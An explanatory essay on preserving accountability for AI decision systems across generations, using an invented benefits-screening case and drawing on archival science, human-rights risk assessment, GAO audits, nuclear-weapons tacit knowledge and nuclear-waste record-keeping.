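# Keeping AI systems accountable across generations: archives, law and education

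## What accountability across generations means for AI systems

Public authorities and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan or a job interview. Some of these systems will still be in use after the people who built, approved and first supervised them have left their posts. Some of their decisions will still affect people after the systems themselves are gone. Accountability across generations means that people who had no part in the original choices can still find out what a system does, judge it and change it. The main proposals for achieving this involve archives, legal duties, durable institutions, education and independent audit.

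In an invented case, a public authority starts using a system in January 2028 to screen claims for a disability benefit. A small company built the system around a language model that it rents from a large AI developer. The system reads each claim, compares it with the authority's files, and recommends paying it, asking for more evidence, or passing it to an investigator. A caseworker signs the decision. The authority handles about 300,000 claims a year this way.

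In 2048 the system is still running under the same name, but the authority has changed its model many times since the developer withdrew the first one in 2029. The company closed in 2035, and the officials who approved the system have retired. A woman now applies for her pension and learns that the rejection of her benefit claim in 2029 left a gap in her contributions. She wants to know why the authority rejected her claim and whether it rejected other people's claims for the same bad reason.

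### Who answers to whom

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines an actor as accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a minister, parliament, court or audit office. In practice, the process has three stages, in which the actor informs the forum, the two debate, and the forum judges. This definition is narrower than the loose sense of good conduct in which people often use the word, and scholars of public administration can check it against real institutions.

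Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires consequences. Some thought that reporting and debate were enough. Bovens held that an actor who faces no possibility of consequences is only supplying information. He did not require formal penalties, since many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone and still obtain redress. On this definition, transparency also falls short of accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. If the authority had put the benefits system's full documentation online in 2028, the documentation would help a court in 2048 but would not by itself oblige anyone to answer to that court.

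By the time the woman asks her question, the actor in this relation is already hard to find. Bovens described how members of committees and departments introduce rules and then leave before anyone can see that the rules work badly, so an organisation's conduct results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its head, every member, or each individual for his or her own part. Bovens thought the individual approach the most morally adequate, but it fails once those individuals have retired. Blaming the head of the authority in 2048 may mean blaming someone who was at school in 2028. That leaves the organisation as the best candidate, provided that the authority, or a body that inherited its duties, still exists in law. The company no longer exists, so information that only the company held is lost unless the authority obtained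 it in time.

An authority can still have a formal duty to explain a decision after it has lost the ability to do so. Officials could run the woman's old claim through the 2048 model, but they would learn only what the new model recommends, not why the old one recommended rejection. To justify the decision, they would also need to know what the authority knew at the time, including the test results, the warnings from its own staff and who accepted the error rate. The forum has a similar difficulty. Courts and audit offices tend to last, but their staff change too, and the judge's technical adviser may never have worked with a model that old.

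Over a generation, accountability is probably more about repair than punishment. After twenty years, nobody can fine a company that has closed, and a resignation would punish the wrong person. But Bovens also counts a forum's power to block or amend decisions as a possible consequence, and that power does not weaken with time in the same way. A court could still order the authority to correct the woman's record, reopen similar claims and change the system.

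Bovens and *An Interactionist View of Accountability* both treat accountability as looking backwards. The political scientist Olsen, quoted in the latter, divided the work into establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to the conduct and the reasons given for it, and building the capability to sanction. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that accountability must also look forwards, as stewardship: "Accountability without stewardship expires at the boundary of the present." Bovens would classify much of that forward-looking work as policy-making or control. The disagreement is largely about words, since under both views the authority must act in 2028 to make a hearing in 2048 possible.

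*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* also uses a welfare system as its example of harm that nobody can see in a single case. Each claimant may have a right to contest a decision, but the system can still disadvantage a particular group in a way that is visible only across many decisions. The woman could not learn this from her own file. She, or someone acting for her, would need the records of thousands of other claims.

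### Three lifetimes

The question of how long an AI system lasts has at least three answers, depending on whether one means a version of the model, the system an organisation has built around it, or the consequences of that system's decisions.

Model versions can be short-lived. Anthropic's public list of Claude model retirements, *Model deprecations*, shows that the company retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 19 February 2026, exactly a year after that version's date. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, also after exactly a year, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, after 14 months. Some earlier versions lasted longer, such as Claude Haiku 3, which had about 25 months. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. The company says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and it has committed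 to preserving the old models' weights, the numbers learned in training.

At 13 months per version, the benefits system would go through about 18 rented models between 2028 and 2048. An authority running its own copy of a model could keep one version for as long as it liked, but that version would fall further and further behind newer ones.

The deployed system lasts longer because the model is only one of its parts. The system also includes forms, contracts, training for caseworkers, an appeals procedure, links to the authority's databases and a translation of benefit law into rules. The authority can replace the model and keep the rest. Replacing everything at once would cost a great deal and might interrupt payments to people who live on them, so patching the system is the cautious choice each year.

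Some automated decision systems are already decades old. American lenders have used the FICO credit score since 1989, and the mortgage company Fannie Mae has used a program called Desktop Underwriter to assess home loan applications since 1995. Their owners have revised both systems repeatedly. These examples show that institutions keep useful decision systems for decades, but they are weaker evidence about the technology, because neither system began as anything like a modern language model.

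The effects of a decision can last for the rest of a person's life. The woman's rejection came to light after 19 years and will reduce her pension until she dies. The World Economic Forum's *Why we must consider the intergenerational impacts of AI* (2021) warned that digital systems can also create a permanent record of judgement that stays tied to a person for life. A model used for one year can therefore affect someone for forty, and switching it off doesn't undo those effects.

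### Grading effects by how long they last

*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) proposes that developers estimate this duration before they build a system. The Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the framework for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. It includes a questionnaire for project teams to complete at the planning stage, in which they give the widest timescale within which the system could affect people, directly or indirectly. Their answer determines a risk grade and what they should examine in their later impact assessment.

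| Widest timescale of effects | Risk grade | What the team should examine |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | None | Nothing extra |
| 1 to 10 years | Moderate | Medium-term effects on individual identities and on social and political processes and institutions |
| 10 to 20 years ("generationally") | Major | Generational effects on the same matters and on socioeconomic relationships |
| 20 to 60 years | Major | Long-term as well as generational effects on all of these |
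| Over 60 years | Major | Long-term, generational and cross-generational effects on all of these |

A team that is unsure of the timescale should work it out before going further, with help from experts and affected people where appropriate. Within the last grade, if effects could last more than 60 years and reach more than 100,000 people, Leslie and colleagues tell the team to form an oversight board that represents the affected communities and to carry out a complete human rights impact assessment.

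The benefits system belongs at least in the band from 20 to 60 years, since a claimant aged 30 may draw a pension until 90. It may even belong in the highest band. A child who grows up poorer because the authority rejected a parent's claim in 2029 could still feel the effect in 2090, and at 300,000 claims a year the system might well pass the threshold of 100,000 people. Another team could reasonably call that too speculative and choose the lower band, which has the same "major" grade but does not trigger a board. A good deal of protection therefore depends on a guess about the 2090s by people who want their project approved.

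The duration question also does little to help whoever has to check that guess. Whichever grade the team chooses, the answer guides the team's attention during its own assessment but adds nothing to the evidence required for its assurance case, the structured argument that the system meets its goals. The wider framework does provide for monitoring and reassessment over the life of a project, but the duration question does not instruct the team to leave behind what a different team would need to repeat the assessment in 2048.

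Two neighbouring questions are useful for a system that stays in use while its parts are replaced. The first is whether the new system replaces an older one that people consider flawed or harmful, in which case the team has to examine how the replacement might repeat the harm. The second is whether a team replacing a critical system has published its plan for avoiding an unacceptable outage. An authority that answered both questions at every major change, and kept the answers, would build up something close to a history of the system.

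These grades come from the 2021 proposal and are not current Council of Europe rules. The Council of Europe developed its own methodology from the Turing Institute's work and adopted it in November 2024. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), its Committee of Ministers approved the accompanying risk analysis resources on 25 February 2026. The methodology supports a binding treaty on AI and human rights but is not itself binding, as the Council of the European Union (2025) noted in its *Endorsement by the Council of the Context Based Risk Analysis (COBRA) Resources*.

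Even so, asking about 60 years is unusual. The World Economic Forum observed that regulation typically weighs trade-offs in the short or medium term. In its work on fairness between generations, the Jesuit European Social Centre (JESC, 2025) similarly judged traditional quantitative impact assessments insufficient for long-term effects. It also found that the European Union's use of foresight, the structured study of possible futures, had been inconsistent in quality.

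### Records, knowledge and memory

Suppose the authority did keep everything from 2028. The woman might still get no answer, because nobody can read the files or nobody remembers they exist. Specialists in radioactive waste, who have to inform people centuries from now, have separate words for these failures. The glossary to *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2019), by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), defines them.

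A record is a selected piece of information, or an original object, that someone has put on a medium and kept with its context for later use. Knowledge is the result of learning, and it lets people understand, interpret and use records. The NEA does not count even an expert's carefully written manual as knowledge, and says that keeping the manual preserves only the possibility of regaining knowledge by study. To preserve knowledge itself, an institution has to keep people learning, for instance by funding a university chair. Memory is awareness of past events, people and places.

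In the benefits case, the log of the 2029 recommendation is a record. An auditor who can tell from the log which evidence the model received has knowledge. Memory is the awareness among claimants, lawyers and members of parliament that software sorted disability claims in 2029 and may have done so badly. It is the least detailed of the three, but the others depend on it in practice, because people must recognise that they need something before they search an archive for it.

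The case covers twenty years. Leslie and colleagues call 10 to 20 years a generation, while the NEA, writing about nuclear waste, calls the same period the "very short term" and ties it to how long staff stay in their roles and how often organisations restructure. Its short term is about 100 years. Over twenty years, an AI authority does not need to plan, as waste planners do, for readers who share none of its languages or institutions, but ordinary staff turnover is enough to make it lose knowledge of its own past.

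Archives, education and law each preserve something different. In the NEA's scheme, an archive mainly keeps records in high detail, and it helps later readers understand them by keeping related records together with their context. But archives can miss the records of private firms, which may have no legal duty to hand their papers to a public archive. The firm that built the benefits system could have closed in 2035 and deleted everything.

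Education, research and training preserve knowledge, but they need money and willing students. The NEA warned that interest in nuclear subjects within higher education may fade after the era of nuclear energy. It expected that teaching and research on radioactivity would probably survive, because medicine, industry and agriculture also use it. Expertise in a kind of AI model that nobody has deployed since the 2030s might have no other use to sustain it. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) calls education the most stable means of renewing oversight across generations, but acknowledges that few initiatives explicitly teach oversight. It also says that spending on education reduces dependence on external auditing. That seems doubtful for the benefits system, because even a well-educated citizen would learn very little about it without access to the logs.

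Law supports records, knowledge and memory indirectly, by requiring particular bodies to maintain them. It sets, for example, how long the authority must keep the 2029 file. The NEA named a lack of dedicated regulation and enforcement as a key cause of loss in its field, though it added that "minds and attitudes are difficult to regulate". Accountability also needs law to preserve the woman's right to demand an explanation and a court's power to order a correction, which no archive or school can do.

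How long a right to challenge automated decisions lasts depends on the kind of legal instrument that creates it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) compares these rights in several jurisdictions and finds that those in statutes are durable but slow to arrive. The European Union, for example, has deferred its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. In Canada, a proposed AI statute lapsed in January 2025, and the comparable protection rests on a Treasury Board directive, which the executive can amend.

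These proposals come from archivists, human rights assessors, educators and lawyers, and no authority has yet combined them and applied them to an AI system for a generation. The oldest AI proposal discussed here dates from 2021, so evidence about what survives twenty years or more has to come from older fields, where records, staff and institutions have had time to disappear.

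## How the ability to oversee a system is lost

To answer the woman's question in 2048, a court or audit office needs the record of the 2029 decision, software that can open the record and preferably run the old model, people who can interpret what they find, and the legal power to demand all of it. If any one is missing, she probably won't get an answer. Older fields have lost each of these, for different reasons and at very different speeds.

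### The record disappears

The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, reported in *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) that 38% of a sample of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible in October 2023. If pages kept disappearing at that rate, about 24% would last thirty years. Pew also found that 54% of the Wikipedia articles it sampled had at least one reference link to a page that no longer existed.

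Much of the documentation for AI models, including test results, terms of use and notices of changes, consists of web pages. Officials who approved the benefits system in 2028 might have cited the developer's safety tests with a link. Their approval file could then survive intact while the evidence for it disappeared. *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save* (Cohen, 2026) describes a body of knowledge in this state as having "phantom limbs". Pew's figure probably overstates the loss for official files, since its sample included many pages that nobody had promised to keep.

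Sometimes nobody makes a record in the first place. This happened at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. According to the GAO Office of Inspector General's *Information Technology Modernization* (2026), GAO paid a contractor about $1 million for a five-year plan, dated September 2021, to modernise its computer systems. GAO moved away from the plan less than 18 months after finalising it, and nobody wrote down the decision. When the inspector general later asked, the senior executives responsible for modernisation did not know how their predecessors had reached that decision.

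The consequences were mild, and GAO had completed 39 of the plan's 61 initiatives by May 2026. Some officials thought their predecessors may have seen a gradual change rather than a decision to document. An authority would also replace parts of an AI system gradually, through a series of sensible adjustments. If a professional audit body can lose the reasons for a decision in under five years, it seems optimistic to expect a benefits office to keep its own for twenty.

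### The software stops running

A program can outlast the companies and skills that supported it. For *Information Technology* (2025), GAO asked 24 major federal agencies to each name the three old systems they most needed to modernise. The agencies named 69 systems, which GAO scored on 16 attributes, such as age, supplier support, programming language, security and cost. GAO then picked out the 11 with the worst scores.

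The youngest of the 11 systems was 23 years old and the oldest, at the Department of Defense, was 60. Eight used outdated programming languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known security vulnerabilities. The Treasury's two systems, aged 51 and 59, are written in COBOL and assembly language, and fewer and fewer people know how to maintain them.

Replacing such systems takes a long time. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of the ten critical systems that GAO named in 2019. Of the 11 systems in the newer review, the two at Defense and Energy had no modernisation plan. Since 2001, the Department of Veterans Affairs has abandoned three attempts to modernise its health records system, and it is now on its fourth. GAO found that a dedicated federal fund put about $1.03 billion into 68 modernisation projects between 2018 and 2025. Agencies planned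 to spend about $83 billion on operating and maintaining their technology in 2025 alone, though nobody knows how much of that goes on old systems. In November 2026, a GAO official was still warning that old systems pose cybersecurity risks (Siefken and Fadel, 2026, *Old government tech poses cybersecurity risks, warns GAO official*).

These figures describe the worst cases that agencies chose to name, not the average federal system. People still use and maintain the 11 systems, so they are good evidence that public systems outlive their suppliers and first engineers, but weaker evidence that anyone has lost the ability to examine them. The shortage of programmers may also matter less in future because AI models can read and explain code in old languages, although they can't work out from the code alone why an official in 1975 chose a particular rule.

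The benefits authority rents its model, so the developer chooses when to shut it down, whereas the owner of a 60-year-old COBOL program can keep it going for as long as the machine lasts. The developer may keep the old weights, as Anthropic has promised to do, but the authority cannot run weights it doesn't hold. Without access to the 2029 model, an auditor can still read what it recommended on the woman's claim, but cannot change one detail of the claim to see whether the recommendation changes.

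### The people who understood it leave

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of a technology whose written instructions were not enough to build it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of the bomb's spread and designers' own recollections to argue that designers rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice. Their definition, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, is knowledge that has not been, and perhaps cannot be, put into words, so documents and computer files cannot effectively store it. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense become uninvented, and a later generation would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them.

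Mackenzie and Spinardi's best evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the American bomb. Their newspaper article from the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, describes how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design in June 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, yet they took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. British scientists had worked on the American bomb in person, but Britain's copy also took longer than the original and differed significantly from it. In the 1990s the American weapons laboratories had design programs with up to a million lines of code, but their designers insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen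 fully experienced designers, and the number was falling.

The enormous effort of producing plutonium in a country ruined by war also contributed to the Soviet delay. Mackenzie and Spinardi accepted that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly, and the Soviet copying eventually succeeded. The history therefore supports a claim about delay and difficulty better than a claim about permanent loss. Delay can still be a serious problem for accountability, because a woman waiting for a pension decision cannot wait four years.

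The United States later had trouble remaking Fogbank, the code name for a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s, and in the early 1990s officials decided to end production and dismantle the plant. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which now looks after American warheads, then needed it again to refurbish the W76. GAO found that the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008 and that the NNSA spent $69 million on the production problems. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* quoted GAO's explanation that few records of the process existed from the 1980s and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

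The NNSA disputed this in an answer published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, saying that it had not lost the recipe and had met the difficulties anyone should expect when starting complex production from nothing. It conceded that the retirement of experienced staff made the work harder. According to a commentary from the Center, GAO's report attributed the problems to poor planning and management at least as much as to missing skills. GAO had found that the NNSA drew up a strategy for avoiding delays but failed to carry it out effectively.

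Lost knowledge and bad management together account for the year and the $69 million, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed. The two tend to occur together, because an organisation that manages a project badly is also unlikely to notice that its last expert is about to retire. Nuclear waste programmes have found that knowledge can be lost when a single person retires.

Auditing an AI decision should be easier than making a bomb component, because the auditor only has to understand what happened, and software can log its activity in far more detail than a 1980s factory could. Keeping the ability to oversee an AI system therefore depends largely on whether detailed logs can replace people who remember what happened.

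### The khipu problem

*The Khipu Problem* (Tallam, 2026) argues that surviving records are not enough to oversee an AI system. The Inca kept records on khipus, which are bundles of knotted cords. Many khipus survive, and scholars can read the numbers on a large share of them. But the specialists who used them left no successors, so it is often unclear what the numbers counted. An AI system has the same problem when its records outlast the institution that could read them together.

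Modern systems make this more likely because no single component makes the decision. In the benefits system, one program finds documents, the model writes a recommendation, another program checks whether the case needs a second signature, and a caseworker signs. Tallam calls this a "distributed cognitive episode", meaning a bounded run of work across models, tools, people and policies that ends in something consequential. A later reader has to recover seven things about it.

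| What the reader must recover | In the woman's case |
|---|---|
| Identity of the episode | Which log entries, document searches and signatures belong to the decision on her claim |
| Requester | Which official or office the system was acting for |
| Authority path | Who had authorised that use, and through what delegation |
| Boundary regime | Which files and tools the rules let the system use at that moment |
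| Evidential scope | Which documents it used, which it could have used but didn't, and which the rules kept out of reach |
| Runtime lineage | Which model version and software actually ran |
| Consequential outcome | What the authority finally decided, as distinct from drafts and recommendations |

Interpretive continuity exists when a later institution can recover all seven from the preserved material "without relying on tacit local memory", that is, without asking the original staff. Tallam writes this as a function, IC_I(e), which equals 1 when institution I can do so for episode e. The value depends on the institution, because the same files may be readable to an audit office with three engineers but not to a small tribunal. Continuity requires more than keeping the logs, but it does not require replaying the decision exactly.

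Tallam then separates three conditions that people tend to group together as uncertainty. The first is missing evidence, where the reader knows what kind of thing is absent. The woman's file might lack the medical report she submitted, and the right response is to look for it or be less confident. GAO's undocumented decision was of this kind, since everyone knew what a decision memo would look like. The second is ambiguous evidence, which exists but whose meaning is open to dispute. The log might show that the caseworker opened the claim for forty seconds before signing, which could be a quick check or no check at all. Tallam would have the institution review the point, let people contest it, and record the disagreement if necessary.

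Unreadable evidence is worse, because an auditor could not even name the missing fact that would settle the matter. The authority might hold millions of log lines from three suppliers with no common case number, so nobody could tell which lines relate to the decision on her claim. Tallam's rule is that an institution should block or restrict such an action, or review it more fully before treating its outcome as settled, and that systems should refuse some consequential actions if they cannot preserve enough evidence for a later reader. This helps in 2029, before the authority sends the rejection letter, but by 2048 it is too late to block the rejection, and a court could at most refuse to treat it as justified.

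Tallam did not test this argument with an experiment, such as giving old case files to outsiders and counting how many of the seven things they could recover. An audit office could run that test cheaply on its own five-year-old cases. Without such tests, nobody knows how often AI records become unreadable, or whether these seven are the right ones. The comparison with the Inca does not answer these questions, because Tallam supports it with general works on cognition and classification rather than Andean history. The definition also looks too strict, because recovering six of the seven earns no credit. A court could often correct the woman's record knowing only the outcome, the evidence used and who had authority to decide. As a list of what to preserve, the scheme is still more useful than an instruction to keep all logs.

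### Nobody can demand the record

A complete and readable record is no use to a forum that cannot obtain it. Recent American experience suggests that this can happen even with new records. In 2025 President Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut spending and staff. For GAO's *DOGE* (2026), auditors asked the Executive Office of the President and 25 agencies about the posts, training and financial disclosures of DOGE staff who had held positions in the Executive Office. Ten of the agencies had not supplied the information by 23 July 2026. The Executive Office answered some questions but supplied none of the documents and did not respond to interview requests. Homeland Security answered a January request on 24 July, too late for GAO to use.

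A separate GAO review covered DOGE's access to computer systems at six agencies. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, GAO could not establish how far the access went or whether staff had followed the security rules, and two of the agencies challenged its authority to investigate. GAO's general counsel told colleagues that some agencies had denied GAO's authority because the request came from a committee's ranking member, its senior member from the minority party. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* also reports that agencies refused to give GAO some records and data of a kind it had previously received without trouble.

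GAO was asking about events from the previous year or two, so decay and old technology had little to do with the dispute. But of the 206 DOGE staff whom GAO identified in the Executive Office, at least 128 had left their posts there by the end of January 2026, and DOGE's temporary organisation closed on 4 July. Whoever gets the documents later will have fewer people to ask about them. The dispute shows that a legal power can remain in force and still produce nothing when the other side declines to cooperate, though one case is not enough to estimate the rate at which such powers fail over decades.

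The benefits authority could face a simpler version of the same problem. Once the company that built the system closes in 2035, a court has no one to address an order to.

### What a withdrawn system leaves behind

Oversight also tends to lapse when an organisation switches a system off, because there seems to be nothing left to oversee. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses the title phrase for the remnants of an AI system that continue to affect an organisation's decisions, legitimacy and abilities after it stops using the system. There are six kinds: damaged trust, responsibility that nobody accepted, human skills that faded while the system was in use, false classifications in the data, routines designed around the system's outputs, and lasting disadvantage for the people the system treated unfairly.

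The debris persists because staff keep using the system's categories, which have come to look like good practice, and because later decisions draw on outputs kept in the organisation's files. Managers who relied on the system would also rather not reopen the question of blame. If the benefits authority stopped using automated screening in 2031, the label "refer to an investigator" might stay in thousands of files. A caseworker in 2048 could easily mistake it for a human investigator's conclusion. Tallam worries about records that nobody can read, but a readable record like this one can also mislead.

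Frimpong gives two cases, and the evidence for one is much stronger than for the other. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed an experimental recruiting tool that learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", and later dropped it. Amazon published no review, so we don't know whether the tool affected its later hiring, and Frimpong acknowledges that any such effect is an inference.

The second case, which has an official record, involves a self-learning algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possibly fraudulent. Dual nationality was one of its risk factors. Frimpong reports that the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, that youth-protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 instances, and that the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Not all of the harm came from the software, since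 the algorithm chose whom to examine but officials demanded the money back. Switching off the algorithm settled very little for the families. In 2021, two years after its last use, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

As a remedy, Frimpong proposes a checklist for withdrawing a system. The organisation would preserve a record of the decisions the system influenced, review what went wrong, repair the harm, let people contest past decisions, and name who remains responsible. An organisation embarrassed by a failed system has an incentive to skip these steps, and Frimpong accepts that adoption would probably require pressure from regulators or public buyers, along with protection for staff who speak up.

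### The odds of keeping all four

To see how these risks combine, suppose that oversight needs the record, the software, the interpreters and the legal power, and that each has a 1% chance of being lost in any year, independently of the others. That rate would be too low for an unattended web page, since Pew's figure works out to a loss of nearly 5% a year.

Each of the four has a probability of 0.99^30, or about 74%, of surviving thirty years. But all four must survive, and the probability of that is 0.99^120, or about 30%.

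Now suppose there are two copies of each. Two archives hold the record, two trained teams can interpret it, and two bodies, such as a court and an audit office, each have the legal power to demand the evidence. The chance of losing both copies of one thing within thirty years is 0.26 × 0.26, or about 6.8%, so the chance that at least one copy survives is about 93%. The chance that at least one copy of each of the four things survives is 0.93^4, or about 76%.

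Checking helps even more than copying. If someone inspects everything every five years and restores any lost copy from the surviving one, oversight fails only when both copies of the same thing disappear within the same five years. The chance of that is about 0.24% for each thing in each period. With four things and six periods, the chance that no such loss occurs in any of the 24 cases is 0.9976^24, or about 94%.

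A file is easy to restore, but teams and legal powers are much harder. A surviving team has to train another one, and a legislature may have to vote before a second body regains its powers. The 94% is therefore best read as an upper limit for an institution that notices every loss and repairs it at once.

The calculation also assumes that losses have separate causes, but they often share one. If the company that built the benefits system held both copies of the logs, employed both teams of engineers and ran the only servers that could load the old software, its bankruptcy in 2035 would eliminate nearly everything at once. A budget cut at the authority could do the same by closing the archive and dismissing the analysts in the same year. The last column of the table adds one shared event, with a 1% chance each year of destroying every copy of everything.

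| Arrangement over 30 years | Separate causes only | With an added shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of each | 30% | 22% |
| Two copies, never checked | 76% | 56% |
| Two copies, checked every five years | 94% | 70% |
| Two copies, checked every year | 99% | 73% |

More copies or more checks cannot raise the figures in the last column above 74%, the chance that the shared event never happens. Inspecting every year instead of every five years would add three percentage points, and a third copy in the same building would add no more than that.

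A second copy does help if it isn't exposed to the same risks as the first. Suppose that two unrelated institutions each hold a complete set of the four, and that the only risk to each set is a 1% chance each year of being lost entirely. The probability that at least one complete set survives thirty years is then about 93%, even if nobody ever checks them. To come near that figure, the benefits authority would need a second holder with its own budget, staff and legal right to the evidence, and would have to arrange this before 2035, while the company still existed to hand the evidence over.

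## What nuclear waste programmes learned about preserving knowledge

Nuclear waste programmes have worked on this problem for decades. Sweden, Finland, Canada and other countries plan to put spent nuclear fuel in a repository, a network of tunnels about 500 metres underground that they will eventually fill and seal. The waste will stay dangerous for up to hundreds of thousands of years, so planners have had to consider what later people will know about it, and many of their early answers involved scaring those people.

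### Frightening people away

In 1981 the US Department of Energy convened a panel to find ways to stop people accidentally digging into a repository proposed for Yucca Mountain in Nevada. One of its consultants, the linguist Thomas Sebeok, suggested an "atomic priesthood" of physicists, anthropologists and other experts who would choose their own successors. The priesthood would know the truth about the site, while everyone else would inherit legends and rituals that made them afraid to go there. In 1984 the philosophers Françoise Bastide and Paolo Fabbri proposed engineering cats that change colour near radiation, and spreading stories and songs that would teach people to leave when the cats changed colour. In 1993 a later panel published designs for warning markers at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico for waste from nuclear weapons programmes. The designs included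 a field of giant spikes and the message "This place is not a place of honor".

According to the NEA, planners at the time assumed a repository was safest if society took no interest in it, and they saw future people mainly as potential intruders. They also expected today's languages and cultures to change beyond recognition, and hoped that people would still understand a feeling of dread without translation.

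Warnings have a poor record, however. They did not keep people out of the pyramids, and later generations may dismiss the fear of radiation as superstition, as earlier ones dismissed the fear of the gods. The priesthood would also deliberately mislead the people it protected and answer to nobody.

Hiding the waste has not worked well either. Between 1945 and 1975, workers at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State buried radioactive waste in a place they considered remote and left it unmarked to avoid drawing attention. People excavating for other reasons later found it.

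Some good ideas in the early proposals got less publicity than the suggestion to breed cats that change colour near radiation. Sebeok recommended planning no more than three generations ahead and having people in each period update the message for the next. The 1993 panel wanted a system of markers that referred to one another, so that losing a few would do little damage.

### From warning to informing

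The NEA took up both ideas in an initiative that ran from March 2011 to April 2018, with members from waste agencies, regulators, research institutes and national archives in 14 countries. It set out to answer five questions:

- Why should people preserve records, knowledge and memory of radioactive waste?
- What information do they need to keep?
- Over what timescales?
- Who should keep it, and for whom?
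- What can people do now and later to keep it continuous and accessible?

The answer to the first question shapes the other four. The NEA still wanted to prevent accidental intrusion, but it now also wanted to help later generations make informed decisions about the repository, including whether to open it. A sign is enough to frighten people, but to decide whether to take the waste out, they need an inventory, construction drawings and the reasons for the original design.

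National programmes still differ on how much to rely on future generations. Scientific American's *The mind-bending challenge of warning future humans about nuclear waste* describes how Finland designed its Onkalo repository to stay safe without monuments, even if everyone forgets it. A 2016 French law requires the planned Cigéo repository to remain reversible for at least a century after operations begin, so that future generations can recover the waste. In a 2017 safety report, Canada's waste organisation assumed that records, markers and social memory would prevent accidental intrusion for at least 300 years, but did not rely on them after that.

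The NEA defines its main time frames by who oversees the repository. The short term ends when the operator closes it. The medium term lasts as long as somebody still oversees the site, for example by monitoring it or controlling how people use the land. The long term begins when nobody does, which the NEA hopes will never happen. Earlier research had mostly covered either daily operations or the very distant future, and had neglected the decades and centuries in between. By the NEA's definition, the long term could begin very soon for an AI system. It would begin on the day an authority dissolved the only team that supervised its benefits system but left the system running.

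The NEA commissioned a study of how information was lost at 21 landfills and contaminated sites in Switzerland, Germany and the United States, all outside the nuclear industry. The more important causes were missing budgets, staff changes, maps that nobody updated, and people who destroyed records to avoid prosecution or embarrassment. Technical failure and physical decay of the records mattered least. Much of the information was lost within decades. Because all 21 sites had lost information, the study can't be used to estimate how often such losses happen.

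In Hungary, operators of a nuclear waste storage facility had to repeat some old measurements because nobody had recorded how their predecessors collected and processed the data. In a survey on dismantling nuclear plants, which drew 11 responses, one project had spent more than a quarter of its total duration reconstructing a minimum of critical information. Its staff also received extra radiation while repeating surveys of the building.

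### Thirty-five mechanisms

The NEA described 35 mechanisms for preserving records, knowledge and memory and sorted them into nine groups. The last column of the table gives one plausible way each group could fail.

| Group | Number | Examples | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated record sets and summary files | 2 | Set of essential records, key information file | The selection omits what later readers need |
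| Memory institutions | 3 | Archives, libraries, museums | Nobody knows the records are there |
| Markers | 5 | Monuments, underground markers | People misread or ignore them |
| Time capsules | 3 | Small buried capsules, large visible ones | Nobody finds or opens them |
| Culture, education and art | 8 | Local history societies, teaching, artworks | Interest fades or the story changes |
| Knowledge management | 3 | Analysis of which knowledge is at risk | The organisation closes |
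| Oversight provisions | 3 | Monitoring, land use controls, planned handovers of responsibility | Money runs out or no successor takes over |
| International mechanisms | 6 | Treaties, shared inventories, training programmes | Countries stop cooperating |
| Regulatory framework | 2 | National law, safeguards on nuclear material | Nobody enforces the rules |

Few of these mechanisms were new. The NEA's main recommendation was to combine them, because it found none that would work alone over centuries. It distinguished two ways to get information to later generations. One is for each generation to pass it to the next, as archives and schools do. This allows people to correct and translate the message, but it fails if one generation loses interest or cannot pay. The other is to leave the information directly for readers in the far future, on a stone or in a sealed capsule. This doesn't need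 anyone in between, but nobody will be there to explain the message.

Using different kinds of mechanisms protects against a single cause destroying them all. If a war closed an archive, a stone marker might survive. If the language changed and people could no longer read the stone, the archive might still have a translation. The NEA also wanted the mechanisms to refer to one another, so that someone who finds a marker learns which archive to visit.

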